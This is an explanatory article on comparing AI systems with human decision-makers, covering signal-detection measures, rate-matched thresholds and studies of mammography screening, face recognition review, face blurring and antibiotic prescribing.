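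In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur the faces. Misses matter far more than false alarms in this job, because one missed face can reveal who someone is. A "restrained" AI suggested only high-confidence boxes, while a "zealous" AI also suggested many low-confidence ones.

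Annotators averaged 1.05 hours per 30-second video without AI, 0.91 hours with the restrained AI and 0.73 hours with the zealous one. They found a larger share of the faces with the zealous AI than with the restrained one. Over-suggesting made sense here because deleting a wrong box takes two clicks, while adding a missing face can mean adjusting a box over many frames. The restrained AI could be the better choice in a task where false alarms are harder to correct.

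When the researchers took the AI away for another 12 videos, annotators who had worked with the restrained AI were slower than the other groups and found fewer faces than those who had worked with the zealous one. Xu and colleagues suggest these annotators had come to accept the AI's incomplete work as good enough. The two AIs used different tracking software as well as different thresholds, so the threshold may not fully explain these results.

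Radiologists can move much further towards the AI's threshold than the Stall Catchers volunteers did. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms from 758 women in Stockholm, half of whom had cancer. They read in pairs and discussed any mammogram that either had flagged. The AI, made by Lunit, used a threshold that matched radiologists' specificity in ordinary screening.

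| | Sensitivity | Specificity | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, years earlier | 61% | 98% | 2.43 | 0.93 |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.25 | 0.63 |

Nobody told the study radiologists that half the women had cancer, but they seem to have noticed, and they flagged far more women than the original readers had. With AI, their decisions moved back towards those of ordinary screening, as individual readers withdrew a flag 168 times and added one only 6 times. The final decisions with AI missed 39 cancers that the same team had caught without it, and caught 16 that the team had missed.

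This could explain why readers in the UK automation bias study, which also used Lunit's software, recalled fewer healthy women with AI, even when the AI had wrongly flagged those women. If a test with many cancers had made the readers too ready to recall, low scores from the AI may have made them stricter.

Because assistance moved the criterion in different directions in these studies, the size of the gain in discrimination depends on the assumption about the curves. The last column uses d<sub>a</sub> with the negative curve half as wide as the positive one:

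| | Change in c | Change in d' | Change in d<sub>a</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000-case example | −0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Strokes on MRI | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Intussusception on X-rays | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Mammograms in Stockholm | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |

Discrimination improved under both assumptions, but the gain in Stockholm almost disappeared under the second. None of the three studies of real readers establishes which assumption is more accurate for its own images.

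### Checking the matches from face recognition

An AI's threshold can also affect people who never see its answer, by determining which cases reach them. Face-recognition software compares two photographs and declares a match if they are similar enough, and a person often reviews the match. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of photographs from four commercial systems. Each volunteer saw nine pairs of different people that a system would wrongly match at some threshold setting, and three pairs of the same person. The volunteers did not see the system's verdict.

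The researchers sorted the false matches by the strictest setting each would pass. The loosest setting wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and the strictest wrongly matches one in a million.

| False matches that occur at | Reviewers' d' | Reviewers' c |
|---|---|---|
| Looser settings (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 1.81 | 0.46 |
| Medium settings (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000) | 1.70 | 0.41 |
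| Stricter settings (1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million) | 1.24 | 0.18 |

A strict setting removes the false matches that are easy to spot and leaves pairs of people who look very alike. Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at a setting of 1 in 1,000 and 21% at 1 in 100,000. But the stricter setting produces so few false matches that far fewer are accepted in total. In a million comparisons of different people, a setting of 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers might accept about 85. A setting of 1 in 100,000 would produce 10, of which they might accept two.

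The fall in c is probably just arithmetic, though Edakoth and colleagues interpret it as reviewers using a less cautious criterion for the harder pairs. The three rows share one TPR, 67%, because there was only one set of genuine matches, so any rise in the FPR must lower c by half as much as it lowers d'. The volunteers also saw all the pairs mixed in random order, and could have kept the same threshold throughout. c would still fall, because it is measured from the halfway point between the matches and the non-matches, and that point moves when the non-matches look more alike.

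At the strictest settings, reviewers' d' ranged from 1.06 for one system's false matches to 1.44 for another's, although the systems were about equally accurate. An organisation that relies on human review might therefore want to test people on a system's errors before buying it. But each figure comes from only three pairs of different people, so a single pair of lookalikes could make a system seem bad.

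### The Swedish screening trial

In the final results of MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial (Gommers and colleagues), d' was 3.03 with AI (sensitivity 80.5%) and 2.81 without it (73.8%). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Higher sensitivity at the same specificity means better discrimination whatever the widths of the curves, so radiologists didn't simply recall more women. The criterion was lower with AI (0.66 against 0.77), but as in the face-recognition study, it always shifts when one rate changes and the other doesn't.

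The better discrimination is a result of the whole screening procedure, because the AI also changed how many radiologists read each mammogram. It gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, those scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of mammograms had a single reader. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI group needed 44% less reading work than the group with standard double reading.

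The AI also marked suspicious areas, so we can't separate the effect of those marks from the effect of sorting the mammograms. Nor can we tell from the trial how much any individual radiologist improved. Sorting could itself change radiologists' thresholds, since a radiologist with a pile of high-risk mammograms may become more willing to recall patients, as the readers in Stockholm seem to have done.

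Gommers and colleagues counted only interval cancers as misses, meaning cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. There were 82 with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining these counts with the sensitivities gives an estimate of about 340 cancers found by screening with AI and 260 without.

The AI group therefore had about 80 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the groups were alike at the start, most of the extra cancers had counterparts in the comparison group that went undetected for two years and so were not counted as misses. The AI procedure's advantage in finding cancer may then be larger than the difference in sensitivity. How much the women benefited is less certain, because some of those cancers may have grown so slowly that a later screening would have caught them in time.

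## How does a rate-matched comparison work?

In the Swedish screening trial, specificity happened to be the same with and without AI, which made the gain in sensitivity easy to interpret. When one of the predictors is an AI that gives scores, researchers can arrange a match like this by choosing a threshold at which the AI and the people share an error rate. This rate-matched comparison has five steps:

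1. Choose the rate to hold equal, which can be the FPR, the FNR or the flag rate.
2. Measure that rate in the people.
3. Set the AI's threshold so that it has the same rate on the same cases.
4. Compare the errors that can still differ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on resampled cases and people, to see how far chance could have moved the result.

### Three matches on the same 1,000 cases

In the invented example, the AI's FPR already matches that of the unaided people when it flags bands A and B. Both raise 80 false alarms, but the AI catches 130 positive cases while the people catch 110.

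Matching the FNR is harder, because no threshold catches exactly 110 positive cases. Flagging band A catches 80, and adding band B brings the total to 130. The usual solution is to interpolate by choosing at random between the two thresholds. If the AI flags everything in band A and a random 60% of band B, it will on average catch 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 110 positive cases and raise 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 56 false alarms.

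To match the flag rate, the AI has to flag 190 cases, the same number as the people. Of these, 100 come from band A, and the other 90 are picked at random from band B, about 82% of that band.

| Rate held equal | Unaided people | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 110 caught, 80 false positives | 130 caught, 80 false positives | 20 more caught |
| FNR | 110 caught, 80 false positives | 110 caught, 56 false positives | 24 fewer false positives |
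| Flag rate | 110 caught, 80 false positives | 121 caught, 69 false positives | 11 more caught, 11 fewer false positives |

The random choice within band B is only a way of calculating, since no clinic would decide at random whom to call back. It is a cautious method, because an AI with informative finer scores inside the band would do better than random selection. It hardly matters with most real systems, because their scores have many more than five levels.

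The AI alone ties exactly with assisted people, who caught 145 and raised 140 false alarms. Flagging bands A and B and a random half of band C catches 130 + 15 = 145 and raises 80 + 60 = 140 false alarms, so all three matches give the same answer. Someone who ignored the cases and copied the AI's output could have done as well as the assisted people did.

### Which rate to match

*Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) plots the comparison on a ROC graph. If the people's operating point lies below the AI's curve, then along part of that curve the AI catches at least as many positive cases as they do, with no more false alarms. In the example, this part runs from the FNR match, with 56 false alarms and 110 catches, to the FPR match, with 80 false alarms and 130 catches. The flag-rate match lies between them.

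The AI therefore wins all three matches if the people's point is below the curve, and the people win all three if it is above. The choice of rate affects only the units of the difference and how easily it reaches statistical significance.

It usually makes sense to match the rate that must not get worse. A screening programme that can't justify recalling more healthy women would match the FPR and measure how many more cancers the AI finds. A doctor trying to cut unnecessary treatment without leaving more sick people untreated would match the FNR.

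Matching on the flag rate suits settings with a fixed number of follow-ups, such as a clinic with 190 appointments. Each extra positive case flagged then replaces a false alarm, so researchers can tell which result is better without deciding how to weigh missed cases against false alarms. They can also measure the flag rate without knowing the outcomes. A hospital could set the threshold before any outcomes arrive, and researchers can match the rates even where decisions hide outcomes, as with the bail tool that recommended cash bail more often than the judge required it.

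A well-known study of bail in New York by Kleinberg and colleagues used this approach. According to the blog post *Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?*, their model could have reduced crime by released defendants by 24.7% while releasing as many people as the judges did. If used to reduce false positives instead, it could have cut the share of defendants in jail from 26.4% to 15.4%. Setting the threshold didn't require knowing what jailed defendants would have done if released, but estimating the reduction in crime did, and that can't be observed.

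When positive cases are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so matching the FPR is nearly the same as matching the flag rate.

### How certain is a matched result?

The unaided people's FPR of 10% is an estimate, so the rate the AI is matched to could have been different. If their answers on the 800 negative cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that FPR would run from about 7.9% to 12.1%, or 63 to 97 false alarms. An AI matched to 63 false alarms would catch about 116 positive cases, and one matched to 97 would catch about 134. The people's 110 catches are uncertain too, so the AI's lead of 20 looks considerably less secure.

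Feng and colleagues had this problem when they compared an algorithm with individual doctors who judged the risk of an abnormal birth in a Chinese programme of pre-pregnancy check-ups. The median doctor had made only about 400 diagnoses. Using a 95% standard of certainty that allowed for the small number of diagnoses, they concluded that the algorithm was better than 46.1% of the doctors.

Resampling, or bootstrapping, accounts for all of these uncertainties. A computer draws 1,000 cases at random from the original 1,000, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and draws the people in the same way. It then recalculates the people's rate, resets the AI's threshold to match it and records the difference. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

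The interval applies beyond the people and cases in the study only if both are resampled. If the threshold stays fixed across resamples, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the target and will probably be too narrow.

### Matching assisted people with unaided people

The procedure relies on a threshold that researchers can move, which people don't have. Assisted people in the example caught 35 more positive cases than unaided people but raised 60 more false alarms. Matching the rates would require knowing how many positive cases the unaided people would have caught if they had also raised 140 false alarms.

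Part of the answer can be worked out without more data. If unaided people had also flagged a random twelfth of the cases they passed, they would have added 60 false alarms and about 8 catches. They could therefore have made at least 118 catches, so better discrimination accounts for at most 27 of the 35 extra catches.

Confidence ratings give a better estimate. Suppose the unaided people had marked the "no" answers they were unsure about, and these were 36 positive and 120 negative cases. Counting a random half of them as "yes" adds 18 catches and 60 false alarms, which brings the totals to 128 catches and 140 false alarms. Assisted people caught 145 with the same number of false alarms, so 17 of their 35 extra catches come from better discrimination and 18 from a lower threshold. The two bell-curve assumptions in the previous section gave 9 and 21 extra catches from better discrimination,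 and using ratings avoids having to choose between them.

Ratings from the assisted arm are also useful because they allow the same comparison at the unaided people's stricter operating point, and an AI might help at one level of strictness but not at another. The actual decisions should still be the main result, as the FDA recommends.

If nobody collected ratings, we can compare people with the AI's own curve instead. Unaided people caught 20 fewer positive cases than the AI did at the unaided people's FPR, and assisted people matched the AI at theirs, which suggests that assistance closed a gap of 20. But the two curves draw together as the threshold falls. With 140 false alarms, unaided people would have caught 128 cases to the AI's 145, a gap of 17, so 3 of the 20 come from this narrowing rather than from assistance.

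### Matching an AI to British mammogram readers

*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) matched an AI to people in both directions. It used ten test sets that British screening readers must complete as a performance check, with mammograms of 1,200 breasts, 318 of which had cancer. The 1,258 readers worked without AI, and the researchers later ran Lunit's software on the same images. Lunit funded the study but had no part in producing it.

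| AI's threshold (scale of 0 to 100) | Cancers found, of 318 | False positives, of 882 |
|---|---|---|
| Average reader | 278 (87.5%) | 184 |
| 10, recommended by the developer | 282 (88.7%) | 111 |
| 4.5, matched to the readers' specificity | 293 (92.1%) | about 184 |
| 10.5, matched to the readers' sensitivity | about 278 | 107 |

The AI was ahead in both comparisons, as it had to be if it was ahead in one. The difference of 15 detected cancers narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), while the difference of 77 false positives was highly significant (p < 0.001). The difference in false positives was larger, and the test set had nearly three times as many breasts without cancer as with it.

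A test that treats the readers' 318 cancers and the AI's 318 as separate samples reproduces the p-value of 0.051. The cancers were the same, so a paired test could well have given a smaller value. The unpaired test also treats the average reader as one person (the next section explains why an average makes for an odd comparison).

The researchers also scored the results by lesion, counting a cancer as found only if the mark was in the right place. A reader who recalls a woman because of a harmless shadow and overlooks the cancer beside it gets credit for the breast but not for the lesion. The AI found 90.9% of cancers by this measure and the average reader found 83.2%, with specificity matched as before (p < 0.01). Requiring the right location lowered the readers' detection rate more than the AI's.

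AuntMinnie describes an earlier study by the same group, with 552 readers and only 70 cancerous breasts. At the developer's threshold, the AI had lower sensitivity than the readers (84% vs. 90%) but higher specificity (89% vs. 76%), so it was unclear which was better. With its thresholds matched to the readers, the AI had a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 77%, neither significantly different from the readers' figure.

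### Two AIs matched to the same Danish radiologists

Test sets are much harder than ordinary screening and contain far more cancers. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* (Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues, 2023) used 257,671 mammograms from routine screening in southern Denmark, where two radiologists read each one. The study compared the first radiologist with Transpara, the system in the UCLA study. It matched them on each error rate in turn because the software had no built-in cutoff between normal and abnormal, and because a hospital replacing a radiologist would want no more missed cancers or no more false alarms than before.

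Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, did the same with Lunit's software on 249,402 mammograms from the same region and years.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First radiologist, Transpara study | 63.7% | 97.8% |
| Transpara, matched on sensitivity | 63.7% | 96.5% |
| Transpara, matched on specificity | 58.6% | 97.8% |
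| First radiologist, Lunit study | 63.5% | 97.7% |
| Lunit, matched on sensitivity | 63.6% | 97.5% |
| Lunit, matched on specificity | 62.6% | 97.7% |

Transpara performed clearly worse than the radiologists. At equal specificity it found 104 fewer cancers, and at equal sensitivity it recalled 3,369 more women, an increase of 48%. The two thresholds differed by only 0.14 of a point on Transpara's 10-point scale.

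Lunit's software performed almost as well as the radiologists, and a reader's conclusion could depend on which rate is matched. At equal specificity, it found 18 fewer cancers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). At equal sensitivity, it raised roughly 500 more false alarms, too many to be explained by chance (p < 0.0001). Both results reflect the same small deficit, but the study included about 120 women without cancer for each woman with it, so it could detect tiny differences in specificity but not in sensitivity. Kühl and colleagues emphasise the match on specificity and call the AI equivalent to the radiologists, although "very slightly worse" would fit both results.

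As in the UCLA study, only the radiologists' recalls led to tests that could confirm a cancer, so both comparisons probably favour them. When Kühl and colleagues also counted cancers found at the next screening or in later years, the AI's sensitivity at the matched threshold was 35.1% and the radiologists' was 31.5%, at almost equal specificity. Whether the AI or the radiologists did better in this study therefore depends on which cases count as positive, and matching the rates does not determine that.

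### Holding one error fixed for antibiotics

The correct answer is much clearer in a Danish study of urinary tract infections. *Machine learning and physician prescribing*, by Ribers and Ullrich, covers 48,406 consultations in 2011 and 2012 in which a family doctor sent a urine sample to a laboratory. The result takes about three days, so the doctor has to decide on the day whether to prescribe an antibiotic or wait. The laboratory then reports whether there was a bacterial infection, regardless of what the doctor decided.

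Here, a prescription counts as a flag and an infection as a positive case. Doctors prescribed immediately for 11,402 of the 18,815 patients with an infection and for 7,470 of the 29,591 without one. Ribers and Ullrich trained a model on patients' records, including age, past prescriptions and earlier test results, and it predicted infection with an AUC of 0.72.

An early prescription helps an infected patient, but every prescription encourages bacteria to become resistant. Ribers and Ullrich give these effects unknown weights, α and β, so that the benefit of a new policy is:

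α × (extra infections treated at once) − β × (extra prescriptions)

The chosen thresholds keep the number of infections treated immediately the same, which matches the comparison on the false negative rate (FNR). The first term is then zero, so any policy with fewer prescriptions is an improvement, whatever α and β are.

| Who decides | Infections treated at once | Unnecessary prescriptions | FPR |
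|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11,402 | 7,470 | 25% |
| AI alone | 11,402 | about 8,810 | 30% |
| AI when the risk is low or high, doctors otherwise | 11,402 | about 5,950 | 20% |

The AI alone would have increased unnecessary prescriptions by 17.9%. In the combined policy, patients with a predicted risk of up to 32% wait for laboratory results, those at 60.1% or more get an antibiotic at once, and the doctor decides for the 53% of patients in between. This policy would have cut unnecessary prescriptions by 20.3%. Doctors probably help with this middle group because they can ask about symptoms and test urine on the spot, which gives them information the records don't capture.

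Ribers and Ullrich also matched the flag rate, keeping the total number of prescriptions unchanged. The combined policy would have immediately treated 7.0% more infections and given 10.5% fewer antibiotics to people without an infection. Each change amounts to about 800 patients, and the two must be equal because the total is fixed.

*Can AI Break the (Mathematical) Law?* criticises the study for relying on simulation, and notes that the false negatives stayed level because the researchers had fixed them there. The result might not hold in practice, because doctors might ignore the AI, accept its decisions too readily, or judge the middle group differently once they knew the easy cases had gone elsewhere. The model might also do worse on other populations.

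Holding false negatives constant isn't a flaw in itself, because it doesn't guarantee fewer false positives. Under the same constraint, the AI alone produced more of them. A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes doctors would comply with a policy that reverses 15% of their decisions, and the previous section described clinicians who missed more when an AI told them it had deferred. The 20.3% reduction is best read as what could be achieved by combining the information in the records with that from the consulting room. A trial would have to show how much of that reduction doctors would achieve in practice.

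### Thresholds chosen on the test cases

In these studies, the researchers chose the matched threshold after seeing the answers. Kühl and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold fixed beforehand would have been more objective, though the software didn't come with a suitable one.

How much this overstates the AI's performance depends on how the researchers chose the threshold. Picking the most accurate threshold benefits from luck in the test cases. That luck matters much less when the threshold is picked to match a human error rate, because the target comes from the people. The effect must be tiny with 250,000 mammograms, but it might not be in a study with 70 cancers. AuntMinnie reproduces a mammogram from the earlier British study showing a cancer that the AI catches at a threshold of 2.91 and misses at 3.06.

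A larger difficulty is that the match may not last. Ribers and Ullrich tested this by applying thresholds chosen on 2011 data to 2012. The number of infections treated went up, so the rates no longer matched, and the reduction in antibiotic use was much smaller. The original result returned when they updated the thresholds at least every six months. Their confidence intervals omit this source of error because they come from resampling patients with the thresholds held fixed. Outdated thresholds caused similar problems at the London screening sites that Kelly and colleagues studied.

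Researchers can set the threshold on one half of the cases and measure performance on the other half. The rates will then match only approximately, and the size of the mismatch suggests how closely they would match in a clinic.

### A matched threshold that nobody would use

The British and Danish studies used the same version of Lunit's software, for which the developer recommends a threshold of 10. The thresholds that matched the readers' specificity were nowhere near each other:

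| Mammograms | Readers' specificity | Matching threshold |
|---|---|---|
| British test sets, earlier study | 76% | 2.91 |
| British test sets, 2025 study | 79.2% | 4.5 |
| Danish screening | 97.7% | 81 |

Some of the spread may come from different mammography machines, and from scoring each breast in Britain but each examination in Denmark. Most probably comes from the readers and the cases. Like the radiologists in Stockholm, readers probably recalled cases more readily because the tests contained many cancers, and the healthy breasts in these tests were hard to read. At a specificity of 79%, a screening programme would call back about a fifth of healthy women.

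The AI's clear lead in the 2025 study was therefore at a strictness that no programme would choose. At the strictness of real screening, the same software was about level with Danish first readers. Radiologists with under five years' experience did more than half of those first readings. This doesn't make the British result wrong, but that result applies to one part of the curve. A hospital should look for a comparison matched near the rate it plans to use.

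### When the lower threshold was the point

Matching removes any effect that assistance has by shifting the threshold, and sometimes that shift is the reason for using the AI, as with the "zealous" AI for blurring faces in videos.

Suppose each miss in the 1,000-case example counts as much as ten false alarms. The weighted error total is then 980 for unaided people and 690 for assisted people, a reduction of 290. If unaided people lowered their threshold to match the assisted people's FPR, they would catch an estimated 128 positive cases, based on their confidence ratings. They would miss 72 and raise 140 false alarms, for a total of 140 + 10 × 72 = 860. The lower threshold therefore accounts for 120 of the reduction, and better discrimination accounts for the other 170.

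A hospital deciding whether to switch the AI on should look at the whole 290. If it could get its staff to flag more readily just by asking them, as researchers did with airport security officers, it should credit the AI with only the 170. But such an instruction might not still work a year later, so an AI that reliably shifts the threshold may be worth paying for even if it does nothing else.

### Equal rates can hide different errors

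People and AI can both have a false positive rate of 10% and still make different mistakes. *What a DBT Screening Study Reveals About False Positives with AI* (Hall, 2025) reports that radiologists and the AI system Transpara each had that rate on 3,183 breast tomosynthesis examinations at UCLA.

| | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Separate findings marked in the false positives | 932 | 315 |
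| Most common type of finding | Harmless calcium deposits (40%) | Masses (47%) |
| Share of false positives in women with dense breasts | 24% | 57% |

Except in the top row, the first column covers women whom only the AI flagged. Someone has to look at each of those 932 marks, so the AI's false alarms would take more work to dismiss than the radiologists'. They would also affect different women.

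Only 71 examinations were false positives for both the AI and the radiologist, or 13% of those that either had wrongly flagged. A clinic that recalled everyone flagged by either would have an FPR of about 17%, and one that recalled only those flagged by both would have an FPR of about 2%. We can't tell from the false positives which cancers the second policy would miss. In 46 of the 71, the AI and the radiologist marked at least one of the same findings. Doctors took a biopsy in 39% of these, and 44% of the biopsies found a high-risk lesion, so some of the shared false positives were reasonable to flag.

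People and AI can differ as much in which cancers they catch as in their false alarms. In the Transpara study from Denmark, the AI and the first radiologist each found 1,301 cancers when matched on sensitivity, but the AI found 100 fewer of the cancers detected at screening and 100 more of those that came to light between screenings. With Lunit's software, either the AI or the radiologist, but not both, found the cancer in 23% of all cancer cases.

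This can make an AI more useful in a team than its matched result suggests. Elhakim and colleagues simulated replacing the first radiologist with Transpara while keeping the second, and a third to settle disagreements. At equal specificity, the AI alone had been 5.1 percentage points less sensitive than the radiologist it replaced. Yet the team's sensitivity was 74.6% with the AI and 73.9% without it, with no significant change in specificity. The third radiologist had 38% more disagreements to settle with the AI. The researchers had to assign the third radiologist's verdict in cases where none existed, so the team's result is less certain than the AI's own.

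In practice, doctors may not have found all of the extra cancers. Elhakim and colleagues cite a study of interval cancers that an older version of the software had flagged and that showed at least minimal signs on the earlier mammogram. The software had marked the right spot in only 58% of them. In the others, a recall might have led doctors to examine the wrong part of the breast.

Averages over a whole population also hide differences between groups. The antibiotic policy kept the total number of treated infections level by immediately treating more women and fewer men, and it also treated fewer infected immigrants. When Ribers and Ullrich instead matched the rate within each group, overall antibiotic use fell by 6.1% to 8.1%, depending on how they divided the patients, compared with 8.1% under the original policy. Losing at most two percentage points of the reduction seems a small sacrifice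 to avoid shifting delays onto particular groups.

### What to report beside the matched result

A matched result is easy to misread without the unmatched one, so researchers should report both. They should give the error rates at the threshold the AI would use in practice, then the matched threshold, the cases they used to set it, and the error rates it produced on other cases. Matching on each error rate in turn takes little extra work, and it prevents a small difference from being reported as a tie in one paper and a loss in another. Researchers should calculate the confidence interval by resampling, resetting the threshold each time.

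The most useful addition is a count of the positive cases caught by both, by the people only, by the AI only and by neither, with the same counts for false alarms. In the 1,000-case example, the AI catches 130 positive cases and unaided people catch 110 at the same FPR. The AI could be catching all 110 of the people's cases and 20 more, in which case the people add nothing to its catches. The totals are equally consistent with the AI catching 90 cases that the people miss and missing 70 that they catch, in which case replacing the people with the AI would lose those 70.

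## Is it fair to compare the average of many people with one AI?

Studies often report the average FPR and average TPR of a group of people. The point for these averages can fall below an AI's ROC curve even if every person in the group is exactly on the curve.

Suppose two people judge the 1,000 cases in the invented example and rank them just as the AI does. One is strict and flags only band A, while the other is lenient and flags bands A to D.

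| | Positives caught | False positives | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict person | 80 | 20 | 40% | 2.5% |
| Lenient person | 185 | 400 | 92.5% | 50% |
| Average of the two | 132.5 | 210 | 66.25% | 26.25% |
| AI matched to their average FPR | 161.25 | 210 | 80.6% | 26.25% |

The AI seems to catch about 29 more positive cases, though it has no information that the two people lack. Their average point has a d' of only about 1.1, lower than both the strict person's 1.7 and the lenient person's 1.4.

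The two people disagree only about bands B, C and D, so on average they flag half of each. With the same number of false positives, the AI flags all of B and C and 5% of D. Band B is 45% positive and band D 11%, so the people are passing over cases in B that are more likely to be positive than the ones they flag in D.

On a ROC graph, the average of two points lies on the straight line between them. The curve bends above that line because each further band adds fewer catches per false positive (4 in band A, 0.8 in B, 0.25 in C and 0.125 in D). If g gives the curve's TPR at each FPR, then for people who are on the curve at different FPRs:

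average of g(FPR) < g(average FPR)

This is a case of Jensen's inequality, and it holds whenever the curve bends between the points. For small differences between people, the gap is roughly:

−½ × g''(average FPR) × variance of FPR

Here g'' is the curve's second derivative, which is more negative where the curve bends more sharply. Doubling the spread of people's FPRs roughly quadruples the gap.

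The British study that compared Lunit's software with mammogram readers matched the software to the readers' average specificity and found that their average sensitivity was 4.6 percentage points lower than the software's. If the readers' false positive rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, their different thresholds for flagging a mammogram would explain about 2.5 points of that gap, assuming that scores for mammograms with and without cancer follow bell curves of equal width.

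### Different thresholds or worse information?

Feng, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves*, warned that researchers in several well-known medical studies had declared an AI better than doctors mostly because the doctors' combined result fell below the AI's ROC curve. That gap could mean the AI has better information or uses it better, but it could also mean that equally capable doctors use different thresholds.

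In their later paper on Chinese pre-pregnancy check-ups, Feng and colleagues show how much thresholds can differ. Among doctors with at least 300 diagnoses, the FPR averaged 23.6%, with a standard deviation of 23.0 points. Some doctors called almost every couple high-risk, and others hardly any. The variation doesn't seem to come from some doctors seeing riskier couples, since the researchers found no strong evidence linking a doctor's FPR to their patients' predicted risk.

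People can differ in skill as well as threshold. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners who judged ultrasound scans of a salivary gland. Two were relatively poor at telling malignant scans from benign ones and were also more willing to call a scan malignant. Feng and colleagues think the Chinese doctors also differed in both skill and threshold.

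Different thresholds probably explain less than half of the gap between those doctors and the AI, which had an AUC of 0.685. If doctors with the same spread of FPRs had all been on the AI's ROC curve, they would have caught roughly 40% of abnormal births on average, compared with about 48% if they had all used one threshold with the same average FPR. (This calculation also assumes bell curves of equal width.) On the cases kept back for testing, the real doctors caught 22.6% at an FPR of 20.7%, which is little better than flagging couples at random.

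Feng and colleagues also trained a model to predict the doctors' diagnoses instead of the births. If doctors rank couples correctly and differ only in threshold, more of them will flag the riskier couples, so a model that predicts their diagnoses should recover the correct ranking. In the Chinese data, this model didn't appear to improve on the doctors' average result, which also suggests inconsistent thresholds weren't the doctors' only problem.

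### Comparing each doctor with the curve

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues propose comparing each doctor separately with the AI's curve. Matching the AI to a doctor's measured false positive rate isn't enough, because about half the time the measured rate will be higher than the doctor's true rate. The matched AI would then raise more false alarms than the doctor normally does.

They therefore used each doctor's record to simulate many plausible pairs of true FPR and TPR for that doctor. Then they looked for the point on the AI's curve that beat the largest share of those pairs on both rates. If that point beat at least 95% of the pairs, they classed the doctor as replaceable and gave the doctor's cases to the AI, using the threshold for that point.

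By this test, 269 of the 584 doctors (46.1%) were replaceable. A more demanding version, which required one point on the curve to beat everything in a doctor's 95% confidence region, gave 175 (30.0%). These are the results of the main test on the held-out cases:

| Who decides | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 584 doctors | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| AI in place of 269 doctors, with the other 315 deciding as before | 33.2% | 18.6% |

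Feng and colleagues describe this as a 46.6% increase in the TPR and a 10.1% reduction in the FPR. Those are relative changes. The TPR rose by about 10.5 percentage points, and the FPR fell by 2.1. About 5.4% of births in the full dataset were abnormal. At that rate, the combined system would flag roughly 570 more abnormal births per 100,000 couples and raise about 2,000 fewer false alarms.

The 46.1% figure is the share of doctors for whom the evidence was strong enough to justify replacing them with the AI, not the share who are worse than the AI. Doctors with more patients were more likely to be replaced because their records gave more evidence. When the researchers instead kept only doctors who were clearly better than the AI, six or seven of the 584 remained, depending on the test.

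Judging predictions by the birth outcome could also favour the AI. A doctor who calls a couple high-risk may recommend treatment, and if the birth is then normal, the warning counts as a false positive. The AI learned from outcomes that included the effects of any such treatment. If it replaced the doctor and stopped flagging those couples, some might no longer get the treatment.

Even a single doctor's result can be an average over several thresholds. *(De)Noise* (Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which pathologists' assessments of the same biopsy at different times had a correlation of only 0.61. A person may also have good reasons to vary the threshold. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a bank could reasonably require stronger evidence that a borrower will repay before making a large loan than a small one. The bank's approval record could then fall below an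 AI's curve even if it judged every applicant's risk perfectly. Feng and colleagues' test avoids this problem by assuming that each doctor uses one threshold throughout.

### Drawing a curve for the people

If there are too few cases to assess each person separately, researchers can fit a summary ROC curve through everyone's operating points. *Docs are ROCs* (Oakden-Rayner and Palmer, 2020) recommends this method, which medical researchers already use to combine studies of diagnostic tests. It cites a systematic review in which at least 70% of papers comparing people with medical AI averaged sensitivity or specificity separately, or used measures derived from such averages.

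A reanalysis of a well-known skin cancer study reverses its apparent result that the AI outperformed dermatologists. The average of the 22 dermatologists fell below the AI's curve, but only four of them were worse than that average when judged against the shape of the dermatologists' summary curve. The area under the summary curve was 0.97 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 0.98), compared with 0.94 for the AI.

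The reanalysis doesn't establish that the dermatologists were better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer estimated each dermatologist's result by eye from a published graph, and the area under a summary curve depends on the curve's assumed shape wherever there are few dermatologists' results to fit. The reanalysis does show that the original average described a typical dermatologist poorly.

A summary curve also accounts for the number of people tested. Researchers studying pneumonia on chest X-rays reported that their AI was significantly better than the average of four radiologists. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer put the area under the same radiologists' summary curve at 0.73, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.83, which includes the AI's 0.77.

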